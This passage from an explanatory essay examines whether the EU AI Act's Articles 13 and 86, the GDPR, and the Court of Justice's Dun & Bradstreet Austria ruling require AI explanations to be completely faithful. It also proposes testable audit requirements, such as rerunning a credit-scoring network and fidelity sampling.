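Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for *deployers*, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A bank might be able to interpret and use a credit score appropriately if it knows, for example, that about 80% of applicants with a score of 0.8 repay, and that the score is unreliable for people with income from abroad. Neither fact would let anyone predict the network's output for the next applicant.

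A system's accuracy is how often it is right about the world, while an explanation's error is how often it differs from the system. A network can therefore predict repayment equally well whether its explanation is good or bad. So an explanation's error does not establish the contradiction that Rao says may exist in Article 13, which he reads as requiring explanations while the system stays accurate. The same problem affects his examples from banking and medical regulation, which he describes as asking for accurate credit decisions and diagnoses, not for explanations that always match the model.

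Article 86 gives people the right to ask for an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. The right applies when a deployer relies on certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It only has to explain that one decision, and "main elements" implies that it can leave things out. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

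Under the original Act, both articles would have applied to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026. That July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. The duties for high-risk systems, including Article 13, now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Whether the delay also applies to Article 86 is less clear because that article is in a different chapter. It covers only high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect before the postponed rules apply.

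### What the Court of Justice requires

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this means. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and disclosed a score that suggested her credit was very good.

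A court in Vienna had to decide what else the company had to tell her. The court's expert wanted the company to disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced over one year, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice took the question to be whether she could demand an "exhaustive" explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied. It ruled that she could demand an explanation of these, but left out the word "exhaustive". The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her personal data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company must explain its system even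 if it is complicated. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

None of these provisions requires complete faithfulness. If a network's K(f) is billions of bits, a completely faithful explanation would be too long to count as concise, so it would fail the Court's test.

But the explanation has to be true of the decision in question. The Court held that if the real assessment differed from the score the company had disclosed, the company must explain how it reached the real one. If an explanation implies approval for someone the model refused, it disagrees with the model on the input that matters most to that person. Avoiding that disagreement takes very few bits, however large K(f) is.

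Matching the network's decision may not be enough, since the Court asked for the principles "actually applied". Suppose an applicant spends half their income on debts and has just opened six credit cards. The network and the analyst's list both reject the application, the list under its rule about debts, and the bank's letter cites the debts. If the network would still reject the application with debts at 30% of income, because of the cards, the letter gives the wrong reason even though the list predicted the right decision. The bank can check this by running the network again with the lower figure.

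The applicant can't run that check, because the ruling doesn't entitle them to the formula. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The GDPR also lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work, so an authority could have the model rerun.

### Whether current methods are good enough

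Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local methods, such as SHAP and counterfactuals, could be appropriate under Article 86 without additional information, because for complex models these methods fail the test for informative explanations described earlier. Yet the Court suggested that a counterfactual might satisfy the GDPR.

The two positions differ partly because they concern different uses of explanations. According to the Court, the main purpose of the GDPR right is to let people give their views on an automated decision and contest it. Suppose the bank tells an applicant, "We would have approved you if your debts had been 30% of your income instead of 50%." If their debts are actually 30% of their income, this one true sentence gives them enough to contest the refusal, even though it reveals almost nothing about how the network treats anyone else.

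If the applicant wants to pay off debts and reapply next year, the criticism from Günther and colleagues matters, because the sentence doesn't state the range within which its advice holds. Article 86 doesn't specify which of these uses an explanation must serve, so we can't determine mathematically whether a bare counterfactual complies.

### Requirements that an auditor could test

Rao's most useful suggestion for regulators is to write a separate requirement for each purpose, with its own set of inputs, tolerated error, type of explanation and limit on complexity. For the bank, such requirements might look like this (the figures are invented):

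| Purpose | Inputs covered | Tolerated error | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting a refusal | The application, and each change the letter mentions | None | Rerun the network on each |
| Advice on reapplying | All applications within a stated range | None | Rerun the network throughout the range |
| Helping staff predict decisions | Applications expected next year | 2% in each listed group | Compare on random samples |
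| Showing that the network ignores sex | Every possible application | None | Prove it from the network's design |

The first test takes only a few runs. The second can be almost as easy if the range is narrow. Suppose the bank tells a 32-year-old that a balance between $14,000 and $20,000 will be enough at any time until she turns 35, as long as nothing else changes. If the network records balances in steps of $100 and ages in whole years, there are 61 × 3 = 183 cases to check. If all forty facts can change at once, checking every case is impractical.

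The third requirement must say whether the tolerance applies to the worst case or the average, which Rao's definition leaves open. An average also needs a specified distribution of applicants, because fidelity depends on the mix. A law that just said "95% fidelity" would leave the result open to argument. Once the distribution is fixed, an auditor can draw 1,000 applicants from it at random and compare the explanation with the network on each. If they disagree on no more than 12, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true disagreement rate is below 2%. Each listed group needs its own sample, since a low overall rate can hide errors about a small group.

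The result also stops being valid when the applicants change. The Burden of Proof recommends that companies document which inputs a claim of fidelity covers, monitor whether new inputs still fit that description, and plan what to do if they don't. If the bank opened a branch that attracted many recent immigrants, it would have reason to draw new samples.

The fourth requirement covers every possible input and allows no error, yet a network of any complexity can meet it. If the network doesn't receive the applicant's sex as an input, changing only the applicant's sex can't change the decision. Other inputs could still reveal it indirectly, and checking for that would need a separate test. The Complexity Gap Theorem rules out only requirements for a short explanation that predicts every output of a model whose K(f) is too large.
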